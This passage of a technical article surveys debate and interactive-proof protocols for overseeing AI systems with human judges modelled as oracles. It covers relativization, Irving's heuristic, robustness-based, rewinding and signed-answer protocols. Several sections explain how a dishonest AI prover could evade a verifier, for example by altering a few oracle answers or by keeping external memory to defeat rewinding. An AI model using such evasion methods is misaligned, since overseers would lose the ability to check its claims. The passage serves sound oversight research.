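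This does not contradict the lower bound of log n − 3, because that bound comes from reading the input. Condon and colleagues let their verifier read the whole input and count only the bits it reads from the debate. They also allow it to accept a false claim with probability up to 1/2, whereas cross-examination never gives the wrong verdict if the truthful side plays well.

In the older result, the verifier flips coins to choose where to look, whereas in cross-examination it follows Bob's log m-bit pointer. Drucker later reduced the number of coins to log s plus a much smaller term, where s is the size of the original verifier's circuit, so the verifier needs about as many coins as Bob's pointer has bits. A random choice works only because the code spreads every lie over much of the text, as arithmetization does in the sum-check protocol. Without coins, a verifier that reads a constant number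 of bits would always look in the same places and could decide only problems in P.

A single prover can save the verifier just as much reading. In the usual protocol, the verifier reads every round because each claim follows from the one before. In their later paper on random debaters, Condon and colleagues make the prover repeat all its earlier claims in each round, so that the verifier can compare a random round with the final one. The verifier can again decide any problem in PSPACE by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits.

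| Protocol | Coins | Rounds | Bits read | Verifier's arithmetic | Formal statement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | About 10,000 | 100 | About 100,000 | Modulo a 31-digit prime, ending with one value of a polynomial | The formula |
| Debate by halving | None | 100 | About 10,000 | 100 additions and one evaluation of the formula | Only a way to judge one assignment |
| Debate with cross-examination | None | 101 | 19 | One logical gate | A circuit for the verifier's checks |
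| Debate with random spot checks | O(log n) | Polynomial in n | Constant | Tests of an error-correcting code | The formula |

The first three rows are for the count with 100 variables.

According to *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci, 2012), a verifier with a fixed amount of memory and no coins can check debates only about problems it could solve alone, but a constant number of coins lets it check any problem in P. Alice reports what several reading heads see as they move over the input, and the verifier secretly follows one of them. In earlier versions, a lie about a head the verifier wasn't following could trap it in an endless round. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026), Bob can concede such a round, and the verifier then picks a new head. For a problem that takes four heads, 35 rounds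 and 70 coins bring the error below 1%, whatever the length of the input.

### Human verifiers and their mistakes

A person can carry out the sum-check protocol by hand modulo 101, but not with 31-digit numbers and 1,000 coefficients. A program would have to do that work, and the person could not tell from the numbers whether it had gone wrong. Random spot checks suit people no better, because a reader cannot interpret a single bit of an encoded argument. Given a diagram of the circuit, a patient person could judge the debate by halving in an afternoon and the cross-examined version in a minute. But nobody has a circuit for a person's judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a debate needs when it depends on human answers.

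Cross-examination protects well against occasional slips. A person who gets one step in 10,000 wrong at random will almost certainly make a mistake when checking all 50,000 steps, but very rarely when checking only one.

A mistake that the verifier makes every time is more dangerous. Suppose it overlooks the "not" in (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3). The misread formula has 5 satisfying assignments instead of 4. In the sum-check protocol, a prover that knows about the mistake can claim 5, send the polynomials for the misread formula and pass every time. An honest prover that claims 4 fails at least 96% of the time. For example, with draws of 7, 10 and 4, the honest prover gets 46 modulo 101, but the verifier gets 93. In a debate by halving, Alice can also win by claiming a total of 5, because the verifier judges every assignment by the misread formula. But if the debate is in ordinary language,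 Bob can point out the "not", which a prover in the sum-check protocol can't do because it can send only polynomials.

The sum-check protocol tolerates a verifier that is wrong in only a few places better than debate does. The verifier draws the final point at random and the prover cannot influence the draw, so if the verifier miscalculates at 1% of all points, the chance of a wrong verdict rises by at most one percentage point. In a debate, the debaters choose the final question, so if the judge is wrong about a single assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰, the total that Alice can defend is off by one.

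*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the same problem for human judges. A person may answer nearly all ordinary questions correctly, but trained debaters could concentrate on the few that the person gets wrong. The post proposes letting Bob choose a rule that marks at most a small share ε of all questions, and allowing him to replace the judge's answer to any marked question with his own. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up despite errors in any such share of the questions, and no argument for an exact count would.

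The set of questions over which the share is measured also matters. One commenter objected that all the questions relevant to a particular claim might make up less than ε of the total, in which case Bob could overrule every answer Alice needs. Measuring the share over the questions that debates produce would avoid this, but the designers would still have to assume that the judge is wrong about no more than ε of them. A reply in the comments suggested estimating the judge's error rate by having teams of experts spend more time on the same questions.

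## Why human judgment breaks the single-prover proof but not the debate proof

In the single-prover proof, the verifier is given the disputed formula. Many claims people want to check have no such formula. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI system. The contract is correct only if a human would judge every passage correct. A program can ask an expert about each passage and combine the answers, but nobody can write the expert's judgment into the program.

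Theorists represent the expert by an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Anyone can submit a string and get the answer in one step, but nobody can see how the oracle arrives at it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a program that consults an oracle to represent a plan written in ordinary language, and the oracle's answers to represent human judgments. An oracle can also represent a database such as the web. The model is idealised, because the same question always gets the same answer and the provers can consult the oracle just as the verifier can. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate used this model.

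PSPACE relative to an oracle is the set of problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve when it can query the oracle. Each query must fit in the machine's memory, so no query is too long for the verifier to write down. A theorem relativizes if, for every oracle, it stays true when all parties can query that oracle. The theorem that debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not.

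### The debate proof with an oracle

Suppose the final formula in the formula game contains a question to an oracle O:

there exists x1 such that for all x2 there exists x3, (x1 or x2) and O(x1, x2, x3).

Alice and Bob choose values in turn, as before. Once they have finished, O(x1, x2, x3) is a question about one particular string, such as 101. The verifier asks that question and uses the answer to evaluate the formula.

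The side with the true claim can still always win, for the same reason as without an oracle. The argument needs the final formula to have a definite value for every assignment, but it doesn't depend on how that value is computed. The translation from PSPACE into formulas also still works. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* states that deciding formulas with oracle terms is PSPACE-complete relative to the oracle, and that the translation does not need to consult the oracle. In a debate by halving, the last dispute is about a single step of a computation. If that step is an oracle query, the verifier makes the query.

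*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states the theorem for every oracle, with a verifier that tosses no coins, and gives only the words "By simulation" as proof.

The theorem treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. A debate before a human judge can therefore show what would follow from the judge's answers to all the relevant questions, but those answers may be wrong.

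### Where the sum-check protocol stops

Suppose the verifier no longer has the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), only an oracle that reports whether a given assignment satisfies it. The oracle returns yes for 010, 011, 101 and 111, and no for the other four strings. A prover can still go through the rounds of the sum-check protocol, but in the last step the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at the numbers it drew, such as 7, 10 and 4. With the formula, it replaced "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic and got 46 modulo 101. The oracle accepts only 0s and 1s, so the verifier can't query it at (7, 10, 4).

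Its eight answers do not even determine what the value should be. The polynomial

(1 − X)Y + XZ

agrees with the oracle on all eight assignments too, but at (7, 10, 4) it equals −32, which is 69 modulo 101.

The parties could agree on this second polynomial, which is the only one that matches the oracle and has degree at most 1 in each variable. Its value at (7, 10, 4) is a weighted sum of the oracle's eight answers. The answer for 111 has weight 7 × 10 × 4 = 280, the answer for 000 has weight (1 − 7)(1 − 10)(1 − 4) = −162, and none of the eight weights is zero modulo 101. If the answer for 000 changed from no to yes, the value would change from 69 to 8. The verifier therefore needs all eight answers, and with those it could count the yeses without a prover. For strings of 100 bits, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

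If a human replaced the oracle, the verifier would have to ask them to judge a case in which a yes-or-no feature has the value 7. The protocol works only if all the answers fit a single low-degree polynomial, so made-up answers would not help.

Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgment, because doing so would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. One could train a neural network to imitate a person's judgments and apply the sum-check protocol to the network, whose calculations can be inspected. But the proof would then be about the network's answers, and someone would still have to show that the person agrees with them.

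### The parity problem in a debate

A single-prover protocol other than sum-check might work without the formula. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues ask whether the number of n-bit strings to which the oracle answers yes is odd. The question is artificial for a human judge, but it makes a good test because changing any single answer changes the result. The problem is in PSPACE relative to the oracle, since a machine can go through the strings one at a time, keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd.

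Two debaters can settle whether the number of yeses is odd or even by repeatedly halving the set of strings. The oracle above answers yes four times, so the number is even. Suppose Alice claims that it is odd. She must then say that one half of the strings has an odd number of yeses and the other an even number. She assigns "even" to the strings that start with 0 and "odd" to those that start with 1. Each half has two yeses, so her claim about the strings that start with 1 is false, and Bob picks that half. Alice now says that the number is odd for the strings that start with 10 and even for those that start with 11. Each of these pairs has one yes, so Bob picks 11. To defend "even", Alice must give 110 and 111 the same answer, and she says that both are no. Bob picks 111, the verifier asks the oracle about it, and Alice loses because the oracle answers yes.

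With 100-bit strings, the debate takes 100 rounds. Alice states only one parity per round, because the other follows from it, and Bob replies with one bit. The verifier reads about 200 bits and asks the oracle one question. The lower bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues implies that the verifier must read at least 100 bits in any debate without coin tosses, because the result depends on 2¹⁰⁰ answers. Bob's task is far harder than the verifier's, because in the first round he has to know the parity of 2⁹⁹ answers.

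### The parity problem with a single prover

Suppose a single prover claims that the number is odd for 100-bit strings, and the verifier has time to ask the oracle a million questions. The probabilities that the verifier asks about each string add up to at most a million. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings, the verifier asks about some string q with probability at most 10⁶/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10²⁴.

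Suppose the number is odd. Completeness requires the verifier to accept an honest prover's proof with probability above 2/3. If we change only the oracle's answer for q, the number becomes even and the claim is false. A dishonest prover can still behave as the honest prover did with the old oracle. The conversation then changes only if the verifier asks about q, so the probability of acceptance falls by less than 10⁻²⁴. Soundness requires it to fall below 1/3. The verifier is therefore wrong about at least one of the two oracles.

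This argument covers every single-prover protocol, even if the verifier tosses secret coins, uses as many rounds as it has time for, and bases its questions on the prover's messages. Adding more provers on the same side would not help, because each could repeat its part of the old conversation. Chang and colleagues extend their results to multi-prover proofs.

An opponent helps because Bob's moves depend on the oracle's answer for q. When that answer changes, the halves that contain q change parity, and Bob leads the verifier to a string where Alice's answer is wrong, so the verifier doesn't have to find it by luck.

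### From two oracles to almost all oracles

Chang and colleagues then show that a verifier fails for nearly half of all oracles at any one large length n. They fix a string q that the verifier rarely queries and pair each oracle with the one that differs from it only at q. Exactly one oracle in each pair has an odd number of yeses, and in nearly every pair the verifier is wrong about at least one of the two. A verifier that ignored the prover and always accepted would do about as well. A verifier that takes fewer than n³ steps already fails for more than a third of all oracles at n = 17.

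A verifier has to be right at every length. Chang and colleagues choose lengths so far apart that a verifier working on one does not have time to write down a string of the next length. If coin tosses determine every answer of the oracle, the probability that a given verifier is right at all of the first k lengths is at most (2/3)ᵏ. This is below 10⁻¹⁷ for 100 lengths and approaches zero as k grows, so any given verifier fails at some length with probability 1. Verifiers are computer programs, so they can be listed in a sequence. If each event in a sequence has probability zero, the probability that at least one of them occurs is also zero, so with probability 1 no verifier decides the parity problem. In theorists' terms, IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every oracle.

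Single provers also fail on more natural problems than parity. Consider the claim that the oracle answers "no" to every n-bit string, which resembles the claim that a contract has no bad passages. If the oracle's answer changes to "yes" for one string that the verifier rarely asks about, the claim becomes false, but the verifier will almost certainly not notice. In a debate, Bob names the string. The claim belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (Sipser and Fortnow, 1988) constructs an oracle relative to which some co-NP problems have no interactive proof.

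Chang and colleagues prove the same for almost every oracle. They use a different claim because a random oracle nearly always answers yes to some string. They choose 2^(n/2) separate blocks of n/2 strings each and consider the claim that every block contains at least one string to which the oracle answers no. This is true of about 37% of random oracles. For 100-bit strings, there are about 10¹⁵ blocks of 50 strings each. If the claim is false, Bob can refute it by naming a block where every answer is yes, which the verifier can check by asking the oracle 50 questions.

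### Why the separation does not contradict IP = PSPACE

IP = PSPACE is a theorem about problems without oracles, and its proof uses the formula. Before 1989, many theorists expected results about oracles to be a good guide to what holds without them. Fortnow recounts that he and Sipser conjectured, after constructing their oracle, that some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof. In 1989, Fortnow and three colleagues proved that every problem in co-NP has one. Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed that a relationship between complexity classes that holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. IP and PSPACE are a counterexample, because they differ for almost every oracle but are equal without one.

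Fortnow argues that nobody should ever have believed Bennett and Gill's hypothesis. A random oracle contains a great deal of information, and one can design a problem that uses it, such as the parity problem. Without an oracle, there is no such information.

People do not answer at random, and they tend to give similar answers to similar questions, so the separation does not prove that claims about human judgments have no single-prover proofs. It does show that such a proof would have to rely on some regularity in the answers, because being able to ask for them is not enough.

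### Dropping the probability gap

Chang and colleagues also found that a small change to the definition of an interactive proof restores the equality for every oracle. They replaced the limits of 2/3 and 1/3 with a single limit of 1/2, so true and false claims can pass with almost the same probability.

The protocol is a debate by halving in which coin tosses replace Bob. Suppose the prover claims a parity for the oracle's answers over all 100-bit strings. In each round, the prover states the parity of each half of the remaining strings, and a coin toss chooses which half the prover must defend. After 100 rounds, one string remains, and the verifier checks the prover's claim about it with the oracle. A true claim always passes, and a false one fails with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To put the probabilities of passing on either side of 1/2, the verifier also tosses 102 coins at the start and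 rejects immediately with probability 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰². True claims then pass with probability 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰² and false ones with probability slightly below 1/2.

As in Papadimitriou's games against nature, the gap is far too small to observe. By the time the verifier could expect to catch a false claim, it could have queried the oracle on every string. Arithmetization would widen the gap, but it requires the formula.

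### Random opponents and short transcripts

Russell and Sundaram examine whether other results about debate still hold when an oracle is added. Condon and colleagues had shown that two debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE even if one of them makes every move at random. Relative to any oracle, such debates decide only the problems that a single prover can. So for almost every oracle, debates in which Bob moves at random cannot decide everything that debates with an expert Bob can.

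Condon and colleagues had also shown that a verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. This result, too, fails with an oracle. Russell and Sundaram let the verifier read about nᵏ bits, for a fixed k, and toss as many coins as it has time for. They showed that, for almost every oracle, such debates fail to decide some problems in NP relative to that oracle.

In the example, the problem is to decide whether a special string of n²ᵏ bits exists. To test a string of m bits, the verifier forms m questions for the oracle by adding a 1 to the end of the string, followed by 0 to m − 1 zeros. The string is special if the oracle answers yes to all of them. If n is 100 and k is 1, the string has 10,000 bits. A verifier that reads 100 bits of the debate can see at most 2¹⁰⁰ different bit sequences for any given outcome of its coin tosses. It can therefore ask about only a tiny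 fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, and Alice has no way to tell it which one to ask about.

Cross-examination still works if the step Bob disputes is a question to the oracle, but the verifier then has to read the whole question as well as the few bits that locate the step. A human judge likewise has to read a question before answering it.

### An oracle that answers at other numbers

Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the verifier in the counting protocol of Lund and colleagues uses its description of the polynomial only in the last step. They therefore give the verifier an extended oracle, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on 0s and 1s but also answers at other numbers. The verifier can then ask for the value it needs at a point such as (7, 10, 4). This makes the protocols for counting and for quantified formulas work again, so a single prover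 can convince the verifier of any true claim in PSPACE relative to the original oracle.

In this result, the verifier has access to the extended oracle, but the PSPACE machine has access only to the original. Aaronson and Wigderson do not know how to prove the result for every extended oracle if both have access to the extension. Fortnow had earlier proved equality with a shared oracle by constructing one that contains its own extension, the extension of that extension, and so on.

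One question to an extended oracle can reveal how many of the original oracle's answers are yes for strings of a given length. Aaronson and Wigderson cite an observation by Ali Juma and colleagues that this works when the extension has degree 1 in each variable, as (1 − X)Y + XZ does. If X, Y and Z are all 1/2, this polynomial equals 1/2, which is the average of the oracle's eight answers. Multiplying by 8 gives 4, the number of yeses. (Modulo 101, 51 takes the place of 1/2, because twice 51 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 1.) The verifier can get the count this way without a prover, even for 2¹⁰⁰ strings. One answer from a human judge could not provide that much information.

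### Irving's heuristic

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, turned this difference into a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues quote it as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is because the verifiers will be humans, whom we can question but cannot rewrite as formulas. By this standard, two competing provers can reach PSPACE but a single prover cannot.

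Irving describes the rule as only a heuristic and does not define exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. Someone may find a useful application that violates the rule, which Irving would welcome because methods that don't relativize are often stronger. The rule applies only where the verifier is a human or something similarly messy. If a program can check the answer, other techniques are available.

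Finally, a result that relativizes may still be useless. An oracle that all parties can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI systems' own intuition. In the parity debate, for example, the theorem holds for every oracle but assumes that Bob knows the parity of 2⁹⁹ answers.

The heuristic also comes at a price, because moving to debate means accepting a soundness guarantee that holds only if Bob argues well.

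### Computations of practical size

The parity problem involves exponentially many questions, and Chang and colleagues assume provers with unlimited computing power. One might hope that a single prover could at least convince a verifier about a computation that involves a million questions, if cheating required more computing power than the prover had. Cryptographers call protocols that rely on such a limit "arguments", and those that hold against every prover "proofs". Without an oracle, succinct arguments let a verifier check a computation in far less time than it takes to run.

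*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this is impossible in general for computations that consult a random oracle (ROM is short for random oracle model). For any time limit t, some computations of about t steps have no argument in which the verifier asks substantially fewer than t questions. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the argument only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

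Suppose the result of a computation depends on every one of a million answers from an oracle, and the verifier asks only 1,000 questions. If one randomly chosen answer changes, the result changes too, but the verifier has at most a 0.1% chance of asking about that answer. The dishonest prover runs the honest prover's program and passes on the oracle's answers, reversing only the one that changed. The program then produces exactly the messages it would have sent with the old oracle. Cheating this way takes no more questions and hardly any more computing time than being honest, so limiting the prover's computing power does not prevent it. To keep within the usual limits of 2/3 and 1/3, the verifier would have to ask more than a third of the million questions.

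In a debate about the same computation, the verifier needs to ask only one question. Alice writes down all million answers, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the oracle is a database, Bob can find the wrong answer by asking all million questions himself, but a busy expert can't answer that many, so Bob has to predict the expert's answers.

Barbara and colleagues also prove a limit on how short the prover's messages can be. Suppose the prover claims that some t-bit string makes the oracle answer yes to each of about t questions. The prover's messages then cannot be much shorter than t bits, even if the verifier may ask many more than t questions. There are 2ᵗ candidate strings, and a short message cannot identify the right one.

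These results concern random oracles and computations in general, so specific cases may be exceptions. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes the same obstacle for AI systems that consult databases, specialised services or people. The paper avoids it either by requiring that a false conclusion depend on many wrong answers, or by having the oracle sign each answer.

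## Conditions under which a single prover can still be checked

A prover that alters one answer in a million will almost certainly go undetected by a verifier that asks the oracle 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues observe that the verifier is much more likely to catch the prover if a false conclusion requires many altered answers. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

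Suppose a program asks an expert a million questions and combines the answers into a yes or a no, and this output stays the same if up to 1% of the answers change. A prover that claims the wrong output must then give more than 10,000 wrong answers. If the verifier picks answers at random from the prover's list and asks the expert the same questions, each pick has more than a 1% chance of finding a wrong answer. The chance that 300 picks all miss is below 5%, and for 1,000 picks it is below 1 in 20,000. The number of picks needed depends on 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the output, and not on how many questions the program asks.

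Sampling alone is not enough, because the prover could list a million genuine answers and lie about what the program outputs given those answers. The verifier would have to run the whole program to notice. Chen and colleagues therefore use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and will probably reject unless the list is close to one that leads to the claimed output. If the claimed output is wrong, robustness guarantees that the true list is not close to any such list. The verifier compares every answer it reads with the oracle's, so the prover cannot substitute another list for the true one.

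The prover could also fill the list with questions the program never sends to the oracle. If the program's questions depend only on its input, an ordinary interactive proof rules this out, because the questions can be computed without the oracle.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many useful programs are adaptive, choosing some questions based on earlier answers. A program might ask an expert to rate each chapter of a contract, then ask about individual passages in the chapters with poor ratings. To confirm that a second-round question is the right one, the verifier would need the ratings, but it has seen only a few of them.

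This lets the prover cheat. Changing a few ratings changes the second round of questions, and spot checks would probably miss such a small change. The prover could wait to learn which second-round entries the verifier wanted to read, then claim to have used whichever slightly altered set of ratings suited those entries. Each entry would look right on its own, even though no single run of the program would produce them all.

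The prover therefore has to commit itself at the start by sending a checksum for each round of questions and answers. Two different lists that are both close to the true one never have the same checksum, so the prover cannot switch between them later. The verifier then works from the last round back to the first, where the questions depend only on the input.

With d rounds of questions, the verifier asks the oracle roughly d/ε of them. The verifier has to read far more than this, because the length of the prover's messages grows with ε times the number of questions. That product is 10,000 in the example with a million questions, and the depth of the program's circuit and the number of rounds multiply the length further.

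### Proofs and arguments

This protocol is a proof because the checksums bind every prover, however much computing power it has. Chen and colleagues also give an argument system, which needs less communication and a fixed number of rounds but is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

In the argument, the prover commits to its list with a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short string remains, which it sends to the verifier. It can later reveal any of a million entries by sending the entry with about 20 hashes that connect it to that string. To change an entry after committing, it would have to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions exist because there are more inputs than outputs, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. The argument relies on the assumption that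 a polynomial-time prover cannot.

The prover then uses an existing succinct argument to show that the program reaches the claimed output, assuming the committed list is correct. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the oracle. When ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries and has a less than 14% chance of missing every wrong answer.

### Oracles that are low-degree polynomials

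In Chen and colleagues' second case, the computation can depend on every oracle answer, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. It must also be possible to query the oracle at any number, including numbers the program never queries. The verifier then needs only one query.

For example, suppose an oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and a program queries it at 3 and then 5. The correct answers are 9 and 25. The prover represents the queries with the polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1, which gives 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. Squaring G gives a polynomial for the answers, F(z) = 4z² + 4z + 1. The prover commits to both polynomials before the verifier draws a random number, say 10. The verifier learns that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 37, and queries the oracle at 21. The oracle returns 37, because 21² = 441, which is 37 modulo 101. This matches F(10), so the check succeeds.

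Now suppose the prover wants the second answer to be 26. It can commit to 4z² + 5z, which gives 9 at z = 1 and 26 at z = 2. At z = 10 this polynomial gives 46, but the oracle returns 37, so the verifier detects the lie. As in the sum-check protocol, the chance that a lie goes undetected is at most the degree divided by the modulus, here 2/101.

This protocol is also an argument, because its commitment relies on the hardness of the short integer solution problem (SIS). The problem is to find a combination of given vectors, with small whole-number weights, that equals zero modulo some number.

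Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. However, someone would have to compute the extension's values from the whole database, and the verifier would have to trust the results.

### Restoring the prover to a saved state

A company that trains an AI model controls the machine the model runs on, so it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability to build a protocol they call a rewindable interactive proof.

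Suppose the prover claims to have a long list in which entries 5 and 9 are equal, but has no such list. If the verifier asks for both entries in one conversation, the prover can make up entry 5 and then repeat that value for entry 9. If the verifier instead restores the prover's saved state after the first answer, the prover must give entry 9 without knowing that the verifier asked for entry 5. Each answer then depends only on its own question, so the answers form a single fixed list, as if the prover had written it down beforehand. The saved state includes any random numbers the prover uses, so its answers cannot vary by chance either.

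Restoring the state replaces the checksums and the hash tree. The prover encodes its list of answers, together with a record of the program's run, in an error-correcting code. The verifier asks for only a few symbols of the encoding, restoring the state before each request, so the prover never sends the whole encoding. The verifier then samples some of the oracle's answers as before.

The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. After reading the program once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. It makes about 1/ε oracle queries, even if the program is adaptive. An honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. In one run, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. Since the prover remembers nothing between runs, 26 runs bring this below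 one in a trillion.

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier does not also rewind. A model that could write to a file, a website or another running copy of itself could leave a note about the first question and read it before answering the second. The verifier would have to cut off these channels or rewind them along with the model. A customer who reaches a model only through another company's service cannot do either and would have to trust that company to do so.

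Rewinding the prover does not remove the need for robustness, because a prover that changes one of a million answers and otherwise runs the honest program will give the same false answer every time it is restored.

### The MNIST experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that predicts a digit from six bright pixels, a setup they adapted from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. The classifier is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. To decide whether an image shows a 5, for example, the circuit queries the oracle on many views of the image and outputs yes if more than half the answers are yes.

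The experiment used 50 images with between 256 and about 67 million views (2⁸ to 2²⁶). The median number of questions the verifier asked stayed between 74 and 80, and at most sizes it was 75 or 76. It hardly changed because the median robustness, the share of answers that could change without affecting any verdict, was between 30% and 32% at every size. If a lie requires 31% of the answers to be wrong, one sample misses it with probability 0.69, and 77 samples all miss it with probability below 2⁻⁴¹.

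At the largest size, the verifier asked roughly 840,000 times fewer questions than evaluating the circuit directly would require, and took 12% as long. Below about seven million views, direct evaluation was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes. These times make the protocol look worse than it would with a real judge, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance. If a person took a minute to answer each question, the number of questions would matter far more.

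The experiment shows that the protocol takes the predicted amount of work. It gives little evidence about whether real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose images with a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size. They also had to count all the votes to calculate the robustness, which a verifier wants to avoid. As they acknowledge, a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and these circuits did neither.

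A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a current proof system that uses cryptography, on a computation without an oracle. The rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. One reason is that it does not have to hash its proof. Another is that it needs a much smaller safety margin than Flock, because a dishonest prover gets only one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, while a prover that publishes a finished proof can keep trying privately until an attempt succeeds.

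### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one requires the secret key. The prover runs the program and keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. It then proves that it has a record in which the program reaches the claimed output and all the signatures are valid. Checking a record does not involve the oracle, so existing succinct arguments can prove this. The verifier never queries the oracle, and the computation need not be robust.

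Chiesa and colleagues want to protect confidential data. A company, for example, may want to show that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, neither a single prover nor a debate can provide zero-knowledge for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation itself. For some claims, the verifier can tell the oracle's real answers from invented ones only by asking the oracle itself, and the questions contain the secret.

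With signatures, the prover can keep the record to itself and reveal only that a valid one exists. But someone has to sign the answers, and Chiesa and colleagues suggest trusted hardware for a database or a model, the laboratory for an experiment, and the expert for a human judgment. The signer sees every question, and the verifier must trust it to sign only genuine answers and keep its key secret.

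The method saves the verifier's time but not the signer's. The prover cannot forge a signature, so if the program asks a physician 1,000 questions, the physician has to answer all 1,000 and sign each answer.

### How secure the arguments are

Argument systems rely on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. For example, a proof that collision-resistant hash functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP. In October, Guan and colleagues cited two new results as reasons for caution, describing both as still under review. The first is a refutation by AI systems of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the second builds on it to give a faster algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

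The refutation has held up. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler one was available a month later. The refutation has had no direct practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

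The news about elliptic curves is more serious because browsers and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp rely on them. Wang (2026) writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that by 4 December the US National Security Agency had announced discoveries that weaken these systems. The details were still unclear the next day, when Cook (2026) discussed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong the usual curves would be if the rumours were true.

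None of the arguments described here needs elliptic curves. The hash-tree protocol and the protocol with signed answers need only collision-resistant hash functions, although an expert who signs with an elliptic-curve key would have to replace the key. The protocol for low-degree oracles is more exposed because it relies on SIS, a lattice problem, and Wang also mentions a new quantum attack on lattice-based systems. Wang calls that attack "galactic", meaning that it would take far too much computation to carry out.

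AI provers make these assumptions riskier. If AI systems can discover attacks, a prover might know of one that the verifier doesn't. The checksum and rewinding protocols avoid this risk because they do not rely on cryptography.

### Which conditions human judgment could meet

| Protocol | What has to hold | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The truthful side argues well | 1 | Any |
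| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | The computation is ε-robust | About d/ε for d rounds of questions | Any |
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash tree | The computation is ε-robust | 2/ε | Polynomial-time |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial and answers at any number | 1 | Polynomial-time |
| Guan and colleagues | The computation is ε-robust, and the prover has no memory outside the restored state | About 1/ε | Any |
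| Chiesa and colleagues | The signer is honest and keeps its key secret | None | Polynomial-time |

Debate relies on one of the AI systems. The other protocols rely on the task, the oracle, the machine or the signer, which people may be able to examine without trusting any AI system. (Some debate protocols for provers with limited computing power also require a form of robustness.)

The low-degree condition is the least plausible for human judgment, since a person cannot answer a question about a point between yes and no. Robustness is more promising. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers is not worth much. If a computation is 1% robust and the expert answers fewer than 1% of its questions incorrectly, the output is the same as with a perfect expert.

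However, some important claims are not robust. If a contract has 1,000 passages and all of them must be acceptable, the verifier would have to ask about nearly every one. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This corrects slips, but it does not reduce the verifier's work when a single unacceptable passage makes the claim false. If the program asks 100 people about each passage, changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 1 in 2,000, can still reverse the verdict, so the verifier would need more questions than there are passages.

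A debate needs only one question about this contract, as long as Bob finds the bad passage. With a single prover and signed answers, the contract cannot pass unless the expert has approved every passage, but the expert has to read the whole contract.

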